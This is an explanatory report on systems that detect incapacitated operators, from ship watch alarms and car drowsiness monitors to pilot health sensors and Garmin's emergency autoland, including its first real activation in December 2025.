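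The controllers alerted their Danish colleagues at 6:15. The Danes tried the radio and digital radio alerts and called the company, which telephoned the ship, but none of this woke the officer. At about 6:50 the master came up for his own watch and found the telephone ringing, the radio alarms sounding and the ship 1.5 nautical miles off course, heading for the shore. He turned the ship away in time.

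The investigators thought the officer was probably in deep sleep, when noise is least likely to wake a person, so further alarms on the bridge might also have failed. But if the watch alarm had been on, even at its longest setting, it would probably have sounded in the master's cabin before 6 a.m., almost an hour before he arrived. Neither the master nor the chief officer could remember whether anyone had switched it on.

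The investigators also looked into why the officer was tired. He had been awake from about 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. the day before and then had about two hours to rest before a seven-hour watch. The ship had eight cabins for eight crew, and only the master and the chief officer kept the watch. A working alarm could have prevented the grounding that night, but it would not have kept a tired officer from standing watch after another full day's work in port. The company has since added a third watchkeeping officer, and its auditors now check how crews use the alarm.

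### How often ships' alarms fail

The Kairit investigators mention that they and others had found the watch alarm off in several earlier groundings. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) reports in *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) that it had completed 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts since June 2009, when ships first had to carry the alarm. In 20 of them, a single person was keeping watch at night or in poor visibility, or someone had disabled the alarm, or both.

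A disabled alarm therefore featured in at most a quarter of these investigations. The figure can't show how well the alarm works when it is on, because nobody investigates when the alarm wakes a dozing officer and prevents an accident. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to know how often the alarm reaches the master's cabin and how often the master then finds the officer unfit.

The captain of the American fishing vessel Eileen Rita corrected course at about 7 a.m., sat down and fell asleep, and the boat grounded near Boston at 7:31. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, found that the boat had no watch alarm and that the law did not require one. Even at its longest setting, an alarm would have sounded in the wheelhouse after about 12 minutes and woken the crew soon after, more than a quarter of an hour before the grounding.

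The officer on watch on the cargo ship Lysblink Seaways had drunk half a litre of rum, according to Seatrade Maritime's *Yo ho ho and half a bottle of rum for Lysblink Seaways*. Someone had turned off the watch alarm and the alarms on the electronic chart, but a radar alarm still sounded every six minutes. The officer reset it each time, and the ship ran aground in western Scotland and was so badly damaged that it had to be scrapped. An inactivity alarm is therefore poor protection against subtle incapacitation, because an impaired officer may still be able to reset it.

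A watch alarm might not have helped on the Solong, a container ship that hit an anchored tanker off the English coast in March 2025, killing one of the Solong's crew. The Maritime Executive's *Captain of Solong Gets Six Years as Court Cites “Complacency and Arrogance”* (2026) reports that the captain, alone on watch, had turned off the system that required someone to press a button every 30 minutes. The IMO's maximum interval is 12 minutes. The captain denied having slept. The jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge found his account "extremely implausible". If he was awake, he could have kept resetting the alarm without responding to the tanker, which had been visible on radar for more than half an hour.

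Crews have reasons to dislike the alarm. During a seven-hour watch like the Kairit officer's, an officer who resets the alarm only when its light flashes has to do so about 35 times on the longest setting and 140 times on the shortest. Nearly every one of these warnings goes to an officer who is fit. Bensalhia (2025), in *Human watchkeepers under microscope*, quotes the MAIB's view that people "can be reluctant to utilise system functions that will alert them to impending problems". After the BBC Marmara ran aground off Scotland in 2021, MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023) listed the removal of both the lookout and the watch alarm among the safety issues.

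An alarm that resets whenever the officer uses the ship's equipment would interrupt a fit officer less, giving him less reason to turn it off. But an impaired officer could also reset it more easily without noticing. If officers forget to turn the alarm on, recording when it is off and having the company check the record would help more than adding another warning on the bridge.

### Cars

A car driver makes small steering corrections almost all the time, so a change in them is more informative than a quiet spell on a ship's bridge. Rutten and colleagues describe systems that monitor steering, lane position, speed and indicator use, and in some cars the driver's head movements and blinking. If the pattern suggests drowsiness, the car displays advice to take a break. Unlike with the alarms on ships and trains, the driver has nothing to reset and gets the advice while he can still follow it,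 although he can also ignore it.

Some more expensive cars have a further stage, in which the car takes over and stops if the driver has not used the accelerator, brake or steering wheel for a set time. There is usually no trained colleague to call, and at motorway speed there would be little time to call one. A car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 30 metres every second, so a timer as long as a ship's would be useless.

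Monitoring a driver's inputs works well when the driver faints and lets go. It works less well when a driver's foot stays on the accelerator after a seizure, because the car may register that pressure as an input, much as the pedal did at Waterfall. A lack of input is also weaker evidence that something is wrong when steering assistance keeps the car in its lane, because a fit driver may have little reason to touch the wheel. Airline pilots can likewise go for hours with little reason to touch the controls.

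### Airliners

Boeing's crew alertness monitor is part of the flight management system, the computer that stores the route. Rutten and colleagues explain that it registers when pilots use switches on the autopilot, display, route computer and radio controls. If they use none of these for a set time, the message "PILOT RESPONSE" appears on the screen that shows engine data and alerts.

The monitor does not give this message below 20,000 feet, during a climb or when the flaps are out. These exclusions spare pilots a distraction in the busiest parts of a flight, when a colleague usually notices silence quickly. But the monitor therefore can't help during the few minutes after take-off and before landing that the 1% rule treats as critical. It is most useful in cruise when both pilots have fallen asleep.

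In the early 2000s, developers were working on a similar monitor for Airbus aircraft, the Electronic Pilot Activity Monitor. It was connected to the route computer, the screen for aircraft systems and the radio panel. The developers assumed that a pilot who is dozing off uses these less often. If the pilots made no input for a chosen period, a visual alert appeared, and if they did nothing for another minute, an alarm sounded.

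Cabon and colleagues tested the idea with 28 pilots on 28 flights, according to Rutten and colleagues. They found that pilots' inputs alone were not enough to assess impairment from fatigue reliably, and that the monitor might need other measurements, such as eye movements. (Sensors that measure a pilot's body or face have problems of their own.)

The finding makes sense, because an alert pilot supervising the autopilot in cruise may not touch anything for many minutes. A short timer will therefore produce false alarms, but with a long one a pilot can sleep for some time before it runs out. A drowsy pilot may also reset the timer by answering a radio call, as the Kairit's officer answered the traffic controllers before he fell asleep.

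The trial was small and concerned fatigue. A pilot who has died will stop making inputs, so a timer will eventually detect total incapacitation. That may be soon enough in cruise but not on the approach. The timer would miss a captain who was having a stroke but still moving the controls.

A more ambitious approach examines what pilots do as well as how often they act. Rutten and colleagues mention proposals to look for incoherent inputs and a design by Watkins and colleagues (2018) that would combine the pilot's inputs with the flight path, weather and terrain. If the inputs did not fit the situation, the system would first give advice and then, as the danger grew, a warning. The design assumed two pilots, and no airline uses it.

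Such a system might notice an impaired captain's slow corrections, which a timer would miss. But it would need a reliable standard for the proper response, and a fit pilot sometimes departs from the usual response for good reason, such as to avoid a storm. These departures matter less if the system only advises the crew, because the pilots can explain them to each other.

### Why stopping is not an option in flight

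When a driver fails to respond, it is usually safest to stop the train, because a stationary train needs no steering and signals keep other trains away from it. Engineers call being stopped in this way a safe default state, which is one that a vehicle can reach without its operator and stay in until help arrives. Stopping also simplifies the question of command, because the device only has to halt the train, and a person can decide later when to restart it.

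No default response to an inactive operator is safe everywhere. A train may stop in a tunnel during a fire, and a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. A watch alarm that stopped a ship's engine in a narrow channel could let the ship drift aground, the kind of accident the alarm was meant to prevent. Calling the master is a better default at sea, as long as the master is close enough to reach the bridge.

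An aircraft can't stop in the air because it needs speed to generate lift, so it has to keep flying until someone or something lands it. The nearest equivalent to braking is steady flight on autopilot, which gives another pilot time to take over. This works only while the fuel lasts and the autopilot keeps working.

Rutten and colleagues studied a reduced-crew operation in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other rests. If the lone pilot collapses, the resting pilot may need several minutes to wake up and reach the cockpit, and then more time to shake off grogginess and understand the situation. A sudden loss of cabin pressure above 35,000 feet allows far less time, because it leaves a person only about 15 seconds of useful consciousness. An inactivity timer of several minutes could not call the second pilot in time, so the aircraft would have to start its descent without that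 pilot.

A false alarm is also more disruptive on an airliner than on a train. If a vigilance device stops a train because a fit driver was slow to press a button, the passengers are delayed by a few minutes. If a monitor diverted an airliner every time its pilots were quiet for too long, it would disrupt traffic and send fit crews to airports they had not planned to use. The Boeing and Airbus monitors therefore only alert the pilots. However, Garmin's emergency autoland, for aircraft with a single pilot, can start by itself after the pilot has stopped using the controls.

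## Can sensors tell that a pilot is impaired?

An inactivity alarm reacts only to what a pilot does with the controls, and a fit pilot in cruise may not touch them for many minutes. Body sensors avoid this problem because a fit pilot's heart beats and eyes blink even when there is nothing to do. Slides from the FAA (2022), prepared for one of its advisory committees, divide the task into three steps: monitor the pilot, detect a problem and take action. Taking a pulse is easy, but detecting a problem is harder because someone has to decide which readings are worrying and write software that recognises them in a vibrating aircraft.

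### What each sensor measures

Electrodes on the chest record the heart's electrical signal (the electrocardiogram) and give the most accurate heart rate. Rutten and colleagues point out that the electrodes are awkward to wear, and that nearby muscles disturb the signal when the pilot shifts in the seat or talks. A wristband is more comfortable but less accurate, and it must not be too tight or too loose. A camera can estimate heart rate from infrared images of the face if the pilot faces it and the lighting is suitable.

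A stopped heart is clear evidence of incapacitation, but a disturbed signal can look the same. Movement and electrical interference can also make smartwatches record heart trouble that isn't there. Smaller changes are harder to interpret, because workload, stress and fatigue all affect the heart. The software therefore needs a reference recording of the same person, usually about five minutes of sitting still, which a pilot could make when reporting for duty. Even a good signal may not be enough, because software still can't interpret the standard hospital electrocardiogram accurately enough for clinical use.

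Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head, and can distinguish concentration from dozing or sleep. Medical versions may need 64 or more electrodes, stuck on with gel, while simpler ones fit into headphones or rest on the forehead. Electromagnetic fields from the many electrical devices in a cockpit can interfere with EEG. Another method uses infrared light to measure the oxygen in the blood of different parts of the brain. It is less prone to interference, but it reacts slowly, and few researchers have processed its data in real time during flying tasks.

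Eye trackers use cameras to follow the eyelids, pupils and direction of gaze. Long blinks and drooping lids suggest drowsiness, and a fixed stare may mean fatigue or distraction. A camera on the instrument panel needs no contact with the pilot, but it can't see the eyes when the pilot looks away, so a cockpit would need several. Sunglasses, changing light and naturally heavy eyelids can spoil the measurement. A camera can also check the rest of the face for signs such as the lopsidedness that a stroke often causes.

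The skin conducts electricity better when its sweat glands are active, and emotion affects these glands. A wristband can measure the skin's conductivity, but the reading shows only that a pilot is aroused, not why.

A system that compares a pilot's inputs with the situation needs no sensor on the body. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, say that an algorithm could detect an illogical input as soon as the pilot made it. But in a long cruise that requires no inputs, it would detect a problem later than a colleague would.

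With all these methods, software that reacts to slight changes raises many false alarms, and waiting for stronger evidence delays the warning. Rutten and colleagues say that a pilot has to be asleep, or dead, for several minutes before the algorithms can report it reliably.

### The FAA's review of six kinds of incapacitation

Reston and colleagues begin their review for the FAA by asking when a sensor is necessary. Pilots who recognise that something is wrong can hand over to a colleague, or to automation, without monitoring. Sensors matter when a pilot is unaware of the problem or has no time to report it. The review covers six conditions that can have this effect: sudden cardiac death, epileptic seizure, stroke, sleep, hypoxia and acute pain.

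For each condition, the reviewers listed the signals the body gives off and the devices that can detect them, then scored each method from 1 to 5 for maturity and validity. A maturity score of 5 means that a company sells the device for aviation, and 4 means that a company sells it for another use. A validity score of 5 means that researchers have established the method's accuracy in aviation, 3 means that they have established it elsewhere, and 1 means that no peer-reviewed study exists. The table shows the best-rated method for each condition.

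| Condition | Best-rated method | Maturity | Validity | A limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden cardiac death | Heart signal, blood oxygen or EEG | 4 | 3 | A loose sensor can look like a stopped heart |
| Epileptic seizure | EEG or a movement-sensing wristband | 4 | 3 | The wristband is not meant for seizures without convulsions |
| Stroke | Camera images of the face | 4 | 3 | Few clinical tests |
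| Sleep | Heart rate or images of the face | 4 | 3 | Heart rate also falls when a person relaxes |
| Hypoxia | Oxygen sensor in the cockpit | 5 | 5 | Misses causes within the pilot's own body |
| Acute pain | Sensor showing whether the seat is occupied | 5 | 5 | Misses a pilot who stays upright in the seat |

Only two methods score 5, one that measures the cockpit air and one that detects whether someone is in the seat. For every method that measures the pilot directly, the best evidence comes from hospitals, homes or laboratories.

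The scores are also less precise than they look. The validity scale records where someone has tested a method, which gives little information about its accuracy. The stroke score rests partly on a phone app that checks for facial asymmetry, but the reviewers found no publication on the app's accuracy. The accuracy of other software for judging facial movement ranged from 49.9% to 95.5%. For breathing as a sign of sudden death, the text of the review gives a maturity of 3 and a validity of 4, but its summary table reverses the two scores.

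Sensors could detect some conditions much faster than others. Some heart patients wear a vest that can deliver an electric shock, and one model treats fewer than ten heartbeats a minute, measured over 16 seconds, as a stopped heart. That would be fast enough for most of a flight. Stroke detection is far slower. The maker of a wrist sensor for hospital patients claims that it detects 65% of strokes within 30 minutes and 94% within 80, by which time an airliner could be on its approach.

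Sleep is hard to detect because it begins gradually. In a simulator study run between 2 and 6 a.m., in which some pilots fell asleep, heart rates differed between the first and last five minutes, but not significantly over the flight as a whole. EEG detects sleep better, but the first stage looks much like relaxed wakefulness. The second stage has distinctive patterns, so the most reliable evidence appears only once the pilot is already asleep.

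A sensor could most clearly outperform a colleague at detecting hypoxia. Thin air can disable both pilots at once, as on the Helios flight, and many pilots in one experiment could not feel the hypoxia that an EEG detected. According to US Navy guidance, a person whose blood oxygen saturation is below 87% is already hypoxic, even without outward symptoms. A finger clip or wristband can measure saturation, though vibration and movement disturb the reading. False alarms need not do much harm, because the first response is to put on an oxygen mask.

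Pain is the hardest to measure. In a study of ambulance patients, breathing rate correlated only weakly with the pain they reported (0.15, where 1 would be a perfect match). This is less of a problem than it could be, because most pilots in pain can say so.

Equipment that works in a hospital must also work in a cockpit. Reston and colleagues assume that a monitor must keep working through turbulence, smoke and a sudden loss of pressure, and must not slow a pilot putting on an oxygen mask. Certification is another obstacle. The FAA's slides list certifying opaque systems, whose reasoning inspectors can't easily follow, as a significant hurdle. If the safety of the flight depended on the monitor, its software could need the FAA's most demanding level of certification, while a monitor that only added to the protection of two pilots would face much lighter requirements. It is therefore easier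 to introduce a monitor that helps a full crew than one that replaces a crew member.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even an excellent detector can give mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose that a pilot becomes impaired r times per flight hour, that the detector notices a share s of these cases, and that it raises f false alarms per hour. An average hour then brings r × s true alarms and f false ones, so the share of alarms that are true is:

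rs / (rs + f)

A detector that detected 99% of impairments (s = 0.99) and raised one false alarm in 1,000 hours (f = 0.001) would meet a demanding standard. If it assessed the pilot once a minute, it would make 60,000 assessments in 1,000 hours and could wrongly flag a fit pilot only once.

| Impairments per flight hour | Share of alarms that are true | Share if a fit pilot can cancel the alarm |
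|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 435 | 69% | more than 99.9% |

The first rate is of the same order of magnitude as the recorded rates of total incapacitation. The other two come from the European pilot survey and are probably much too high. One is the rate for taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague, and the other is the rate for noticing a subtle incapacitation.

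If impairment occurred once per million flight hours and a detector gave one false alarm per 1,000 hours, 999 of every 1,000 alarms would be false. Over the 85.7 million flight hours that DeJohn and colleagues studied, one such detector per aircraft would have raised about 85,700 false alarms and 85 true ones. A pilot with 9,306 hours, the average in the European survey, would have set off about nine false alarms and had less than a 1% chance of causing a true one. Pilots would soon expect the alarm to be wrong. Hospitals have this problem with heart monitors, and researchers have tried raising thresholds, waiting longer before the alarm sounds and adjusting the settings to the patient.

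The third column of the table shows an easier remedy, in which the system asks the pilot to respond, for example by pressing a button, before it calls anyone else. If only one fit pilot in 1,000 fails to respond, false alarms drop from one per 1,000 hours to one per million hours, and about half of the remaining alarms are true.

This improvement depends on two assumptions. The first is that no impaired pilot responds to the prompt. A dead or unconscious pilot won't, but a pilot having a stroke may still press a button. If half of the impaired pilots responded, only a third of the remaining alarms would be true and, more seriously, the system would dismiss half of the real cases. The second assumption is that the sensor's mistakes are unrelated to the pilot's failure to respond. But a fit pilot who has turned away from the camera to deal with something else may also miss the prompt. If one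 in 100 such pilots missed it, 9% of alarms would be true rather than 50%.

A prompt is therefore a good test for a collapse and a poor one for subtle impairment.

How many false alarms pilots can tolerate depends on what each alarm does. In a reduced-crew flight, an alarm might only wake the resting pilot. If the other pilot were alone for two to two and a half hours at a time, one false alarm per 1,000 hours would disturb about one rest in 400 to 500, which most pilots could probably accept. An alarm that handed the aircraft to the automation would need much better evidence, because even with the prompt, half of those takeovers would displace a fit pilot.

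Drowsiness is the most promising condition to detect because it is common. If its true rate were close to the survey's, most warnings would be correct, and the system could give them to the drowsy pilot, who may still be able to act on them.

### How many missed cases are acceptable?

A detector also has to catch enough real cases. Rutten and colleagues derive a limit from the European certification rules for large aircraft, which require failures to be rarer the worse their consequences. They class a failure to detect incapacitation while one pilot flies the cruise alone as "major", so its probability should be about one in 100,000 per flight hour or less. The limit is the contractors' own reasoning, and EASA does not propose it in their report.

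The limit gives odd results when applied to missed cases. If impairments occur at rate r and the detector catches a share s of them, the rate of missed cases is r × (1 − s).

- At one impairment per million hours, an aircraft with no detector would miss one case per million hours. It would meet the limit with a factor of ten to spare.
- At one per 10,000 hours, the detector would have to catch at least 90% of cases.
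- At one per 435 hours, it would have to catch about 99.6%.

The same limit can therefore require no detector at all or a nearly perfect one, depending on how often pilots are impaired, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. The weakness is greatest for sudden death, which is rare enough to meet the limit without any detector, though it is among the conditions that most obviously call for one.

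The limit could instead mean that the equipment must not break down more than once in 100,000 hours, whether or not a pilot is ill. That would be a sensible reliability requirement, but a detector that never broke down could meet it and still miss half of all strokes.

The "major" label is also open to question. It fits when a pilot collapses in quiet cruise, because the autopilot keeps flying and the resting pilot comes back at the planned time. It fits less well when the collapse is followed by a loss of cabin pressure, or when a confused pilot is still operating the controls. If every missed case ended in a fatal crash, the detector would have to miss no more than one case in 1,000 to meet ICAO's target of one such accident per billion hours, even if impairment occurred only once per million hours.

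A better requirement would state, for each condition, what share of cases the detector must catch, how quickly, and how many false alarms it may raise. For example, a monitor might have to detect a stopped heart within seconds but be allowed more time to detect drowsiness. Tests could show whether a product met the requirement even if no one knew how often pilots fall ill.

### The European study of reduced-crew flight

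Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres to study whether such flights could be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls throughout. The centres reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. In the final report, published in June 2025, Zon and Roelen conclude that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". That is weaker than finding that the flights would be less safe, but anyone who wants to remove a safeguard normally has to show that the replacement works.

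Detecting incapacitation is one of the main obstacles. Zon and Roelen say that a monitor should perform as well as a co-pilot, and use 90 seconds as the benchmark for speed. They judge that current sensors can't match a human's accuracy, especially for partial or subtle incapacitation. A co-pilot can notice many signs and ask the pilot about them.

The benchmark is weak because it is the average from the 1971 simulator study, in which a quarter of the sessions ended in a crash. A monitor that only matched those crews would not be good enough. The project's simulator experiments examined fatigue, waking and the handling of failures. They did not test a detector against co-pilots on the same cases, so the judgement about accuracy comes from the literature on sensors.

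Manufacturers told the researchers that their aircraft would have pilot monitoring systems, but gave no details of what these contain or can detect. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites a 2022 Airbus presentation whose design aims include managing incapacitation and drowsiness and preserving the pilot's role, but the presentation does not explain how the aircraft would achieve them. An undisclosed system may be better than anything in the published literature, but a regulator can't rely on it until someone tests it.

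Zon and Roelen also expect pilots to accept only non-invasive monitoring. That would rule out electrocardiograms, EEG and body temperature measurements, which give the most direct evidence of impairment. Designers would then have to rely mainly on cameras and on the pilot's use of the controls.

Pilots may also be more likely to become drowsy when they are alone. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The experiment involved few crews and took place in a simulator at night, so its results may not carry over to real flights. If solo flying does make pilots sleepier, there would be more drowsiness for the monitor to detect than in today's cockpits.

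One manufacturer suggested that cabin crew check on the lone pilot. If a flight attendant looked in every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would wait seven and a half minutes on average for someone to notice, five times as long as the benchmark. The attendant would probably notice a collapse but might miss a pilot who was merely confused, and standard questions would become less useful with repetition. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

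Detection is only part of the problem, because the resting pilot must then take over. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The simulator crews did not perform measurably worse after an interrupted rest, but they reported difficulty in working as a team again. The report lists two more difficulties that no health monitor would solve:

- **Missing cross-checks.** One pilot, flying alone during a simulated medical emergency in the cabin, chose an unsuitable airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned. Almost all the pilots in that experiment were concerned about losing the second pilot's checks.
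- **Toilet breaks.** The lone pilot has to stay strapped in for 120 to 150 minutes. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average.

Pilots in the European survey also worried about loneliness, boredom, and too much work for one person in busy phases of flight. Manufacturers may discount these views because the change could affect pilots' jobs, but the simulator results are consistent with them on fatigue and cross-checking.

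A monitor would have to perform far better on a flight with only one pilot from take-off to landing. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck say that near the ground it would have to detect incapacitation almost instantly, and that the performance of current sensors is "not yet sufficient". Even in the heart vest's 16-second window, an aircraft descending at a normal 700 feet a minute loses nearly 190 feet. They also cite US accident data from 1980 to 1989, when pilots became incapacitated on 32 charter and other on-demand flights and 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. In the same decade, pilots on scheduled airline flights became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot landed safely every time.

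### Medical privacy

A monitor that can detect heart problems also collects medical data that could end a pilot's career. Rutten and colleagues say that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and national medical confidentiality laws prohibit using a person's medical data except for medical treatment or an approved scientific study. They conclude that these laws, or pilots' refusal, may prevent any monitoring of vital signs. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck say only that the regulation restricts the use of personal data. A restriction, unlike a prohibition, leaves room for rules that would permit monitoring under strict conditions.

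Privacy also conflicts with accuracy. A single threshold for all pilots requires no personal history, but it will be wrong for some, such as a very fit pilot whose heart normally beats slowly. An individual threshold works better but requires recordings of that pilot awake and asleep. Storing more personal data would probably reduce false alarms, but it would also increase the harm a leak or misuse could do.

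Some data need never leave the aircraft, because the system could compare the reading with the pilot's reference recording, raise an alarm if necessary and then delete both. Rutten and colleagues say that monitors should record no more than they strictly need and that confidentiality requires robust arrangements. But deletion would leave investigators with less evidence after a false alarm and engineers with less data for improving the detector. A pilot wrongly flagged as unfit might also want the recording kept.

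If the monitor reported every irregular heartbeat to the employer, pilots would have the same reason to resist it as they have to hide illnesses from medical examiners. Reston and colleagues suggest a way to give some pilots a reason to welcome monitoring. An authority could let a pilot with a normally disqualifying condition fly if the aircraft monitored that condition and could cope if the pilot collapsed. Their examples are blood glucose monitoring for a pilot on diabetes medication and heart monitoring for one with stable angina (chest pain from narrowed arteries). They only sketch the idea, without figures for the risk an authority should accept, and it depends on detectors that do not yet exist for airliners.

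### Why no sensor measures intent

A pilot who intends harm can still fly the aircraft and may show no physical sign of illness, so these sensors may have nothing to detect. The Germanwings co-pilot kept adjusting the aircraft's speed during the descent, so an activity monitor would have registered him as fit and active.

Heart rate and skin conductance respond to emotion, but the same reading could come from fear, anger, a difficult approach or an argument at home. A pilot who has settled on a plan to cause harm may also be calm. Reston and colleagues left panic attacks out of their review because the signs vary so much between people that a system would probably need a baseline for each pilot. Intent to harm is harder still to detect, since researchers can't ethically create it in an experiment and there are too few real cases to train software on.

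Assume that a pilot planning a mass killing is flying in one hour out of 100 million. Even if someone built a sensor for intent as accurate as the imaginary detector above, only about one alarm in 100,000 would be true. The other alarms would put innocent pilots under suspicion, and a prompt could not clear them, because a guilty pilot would answer it just as readily.

Software that compares a pilot's inputs with the situation comes closer than sensors that monitor the pilot's body, because it can react to a dangerous action without identifying the motive. It would treat a deliberate descent towards mountains and a mistyped altitude the same way. The altitude the Germanwings co-pilot selected was much better evidence of danger than his pulse could have been.

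## What can an aircraft do by itself when no pilot is able to fly?

Detecting an unconscious pilot is of little use unless someone or something else can fly the aircraft. An airliner's autopilot can follow a route and land, but a pilot has to choose the airport, set up the approach and lower the wheels. When the Helios crew lost consciousness in 2005, the autopilot flew the stored route to the Athens area and circled there until the engines ran out of fuel. Some light aircraft can now choose an airport, set up the approach, lower the wheels and land without a pilot. Other automatic functions perform only one task, such as descending to thicker air or pulling away from the ground.

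### Garmin's emergency autoland

Garmin, an American maker of cockpit electronics, designed its emergency autoland for aircraft that often fly with one pilot. According to The Air Current, an aviation news publication, the system was inspired by a Learjet that lost cabin pressure and crashed in South Dakota in 1999, killing all six people on board. Its pilots had not answered controllers for nearly four hours.

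The FAA first certified Garmin Autoland in 2020. Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that the system is available on more than 15 models, from piston aircraft to twin-engine jets.

The British regulator describes how it works in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice for pilots, controllers and airports. Four things can start it:

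- A pilot or passenger presses a clearly marked button.
- The pilot does not use the controls for a set time.
- The aircraft flies erratically, the autopilot levels it, and the pilot still does nothing.
- The cabin loses pressure, and the pilot does not intervene during the automatic descent that follows.

A delay then gives a fit pilot time to cancel. It lasts up to ten seconds after someone presses the button, depending on the aircraft, and two minutes after an automatic start. After that, a pilot can still take back control at any time by pressing the autopilot disconnect button, even if that pilot is impaired.

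If nobody cancels, the system works through these steps:

1. It sets the transponder, which identifies the aircraft on radar, to the emergency code. It broadcasts a mayday on the pilot's last frequency and on the emergency frequency, and alerts Garmin by satellite.
2. It flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless terrain is close. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, the pause lets controllers move other traffic.
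3. It looks for airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the range of the remaining fuel if that is less. It ranks them by factors such as weather, wind and runway length, and prefers those with a control tower.
4. It flies to the start of the final approach, avoiding terrain and any bad weather it has data about. If it arrives too high, it circles down.
5. Within 12 nautical miles of the airport, it switches to the tower's frequency and repeats its intentions every 90 seconds.
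6. It follows a satellite-guided approach and uses a radio altimeter to time the flare, when the nose rises just before touchdown.
7. It brakes to a stop on the runway, shuts down the engines on some models, and announces that the aircraft is blocking the runway.

Screens and a recorded voice tell the passengers what is happening. Passengers can also speak to controllers, and the automatic messages pause while they do. The Air Current reports that Garmin designed the touchscreen to keep passengers' hands away from the flight controls and the disconnect button, because the company worried about what frightened passengers might do.

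The system does not detect other aircraft or obey controllers' instructions. It will land even if a vehicle is on the runway, because it can't break off the approach and try again. According to the FAA's notice, the system does not check announcements of closed runways. The newer British notice says that recent software does, but that some aircraft still have older versions. If the satellite signal fails, the aircraft flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns.

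Controllers therefore have to clear the airspace and the runway for an aircraft that will not change where it flies or lands. To test this, the European regulator and the French authorities ran a full trial with air traffic services, in which a Daher TBM 940 landed and shut down without its pilot's help, according to EASA's *Emergency Autoland*.

### The first real emergency

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet and that both pilots immediately put on their oxygen masks. The automatic descent engaged, then the autoland, and the aircraft landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan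 Airport near Denver.

A synthetic voice on the tower frequency announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes, although neither pilot was incapacitated. The controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic.

The operator said the pilots chose to leave the system engaged while they monitored it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned, because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft, and they did not know why the pressure had failed. It also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function". The pilots could not let the system keep flying while they took back only the radio. In a recording quoted by The Air Current, one of them says they could transmit only on the emergency frequency.

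This explanation comes from a company with an interest in defending its crew, and the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current reported on the flight. Other evidence supports the claim that they were conscious. A corporate pilot nearby told AIN that he had heard someone report a loss of pressure on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask. According to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, local television reported that neither man needed treatment. The next day the King Air flew to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet, low enough to fly without pressurizing the cabin.

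None of this confirms why they left the system engaged. The FAA said it was investigating, and the NTSB said it was collecting information to decide whether to investigate. AvBrief says the aircraft was already bound for the airport where it landed, so letting the system continue did not require a diversion.

The flight shows a weakness in treating a lack of response as proof of incapacitation. Prompting the pilot prevents false alarms only if fit pilots answer, and these two had a reason not to. The system then reported incapacitation by radio to controllers and rescuers without being able to confirm it. "No pilot response" would have been accurate and would still have led controllers to clear the runway.

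In *He Says, She Says*, Joe and Deanna Casey, married instructors who train King Air pilots, disagree about the crew's decision. Joe argues that the pilots who best handle a sudden loss of pressure take the controls and fly, while the worst start by pressing buttons. He thinks the flight would have ended safely without the system, and worries that praise for it will weaken hand-flying. Deanna considers the decision a legitimate use of the captain's emergency authority, though she would probably have decided differently. She expects future training to favour switching the system off, since a fit crew can choose the runway and tell controllers what is wrong.

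### Why the system suits unfit pilots better than fit ones

Garmin and the FAA assumed in their safety case that the pilot could no longer fly. A Garmin executive told The Air Current that losing the crew was a "post-catastrophic" event, after which the chances of a good outcome were low. Garmin's system could therefore meet lower reliability standards than the automatic landing systems on airliners, which need two or three independent autopilots and radio altimeters. The executive would not say which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

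To see why this is reasonable, suppose the system crashes on one landing in 100 (an invented figure). When the only pilot has collapsed and no passenger can fly, nearly every flight would crash without the system, so it would save about 99 in 100. Two conscious pilots with oxygen would presumably crash on far fewer than one landing in 100, so using the system would put them in more danger.

The King Air's flight manual supplement reflects this assumption. It limits use to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation", and the FAA told The Air Current that a partially incapacitated pilot may use the system too. King Air magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* says the system is also meant to help in other emergencies. The manual is the better source on what the FAA approved, but US rules also let a captain depart from any rule as far as an emergency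 requires, and the operator cited that authority.

Fit crews need to know the system's limits if they are to supervise it. The Air Current found that the supplement does not mention that the system cannot break off a landing, and it was unclear whether any operator had formal training or procedures for pilots who leave the system on. Garmin said it was learning from the flight.

### What one activation can show

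Nobody had pressed the system's button in an emergency by December 2025, but that is no evidence against the system, which Joe Casey had long called "a solution looking for a problem". He estimates that aircraft with it had flown about 250,000 hours by then. Evans and Radcliffe found about 0.29 incapacitations per million hours among British professional pilots, and at that rate only 0.07 would be expected in those hours.

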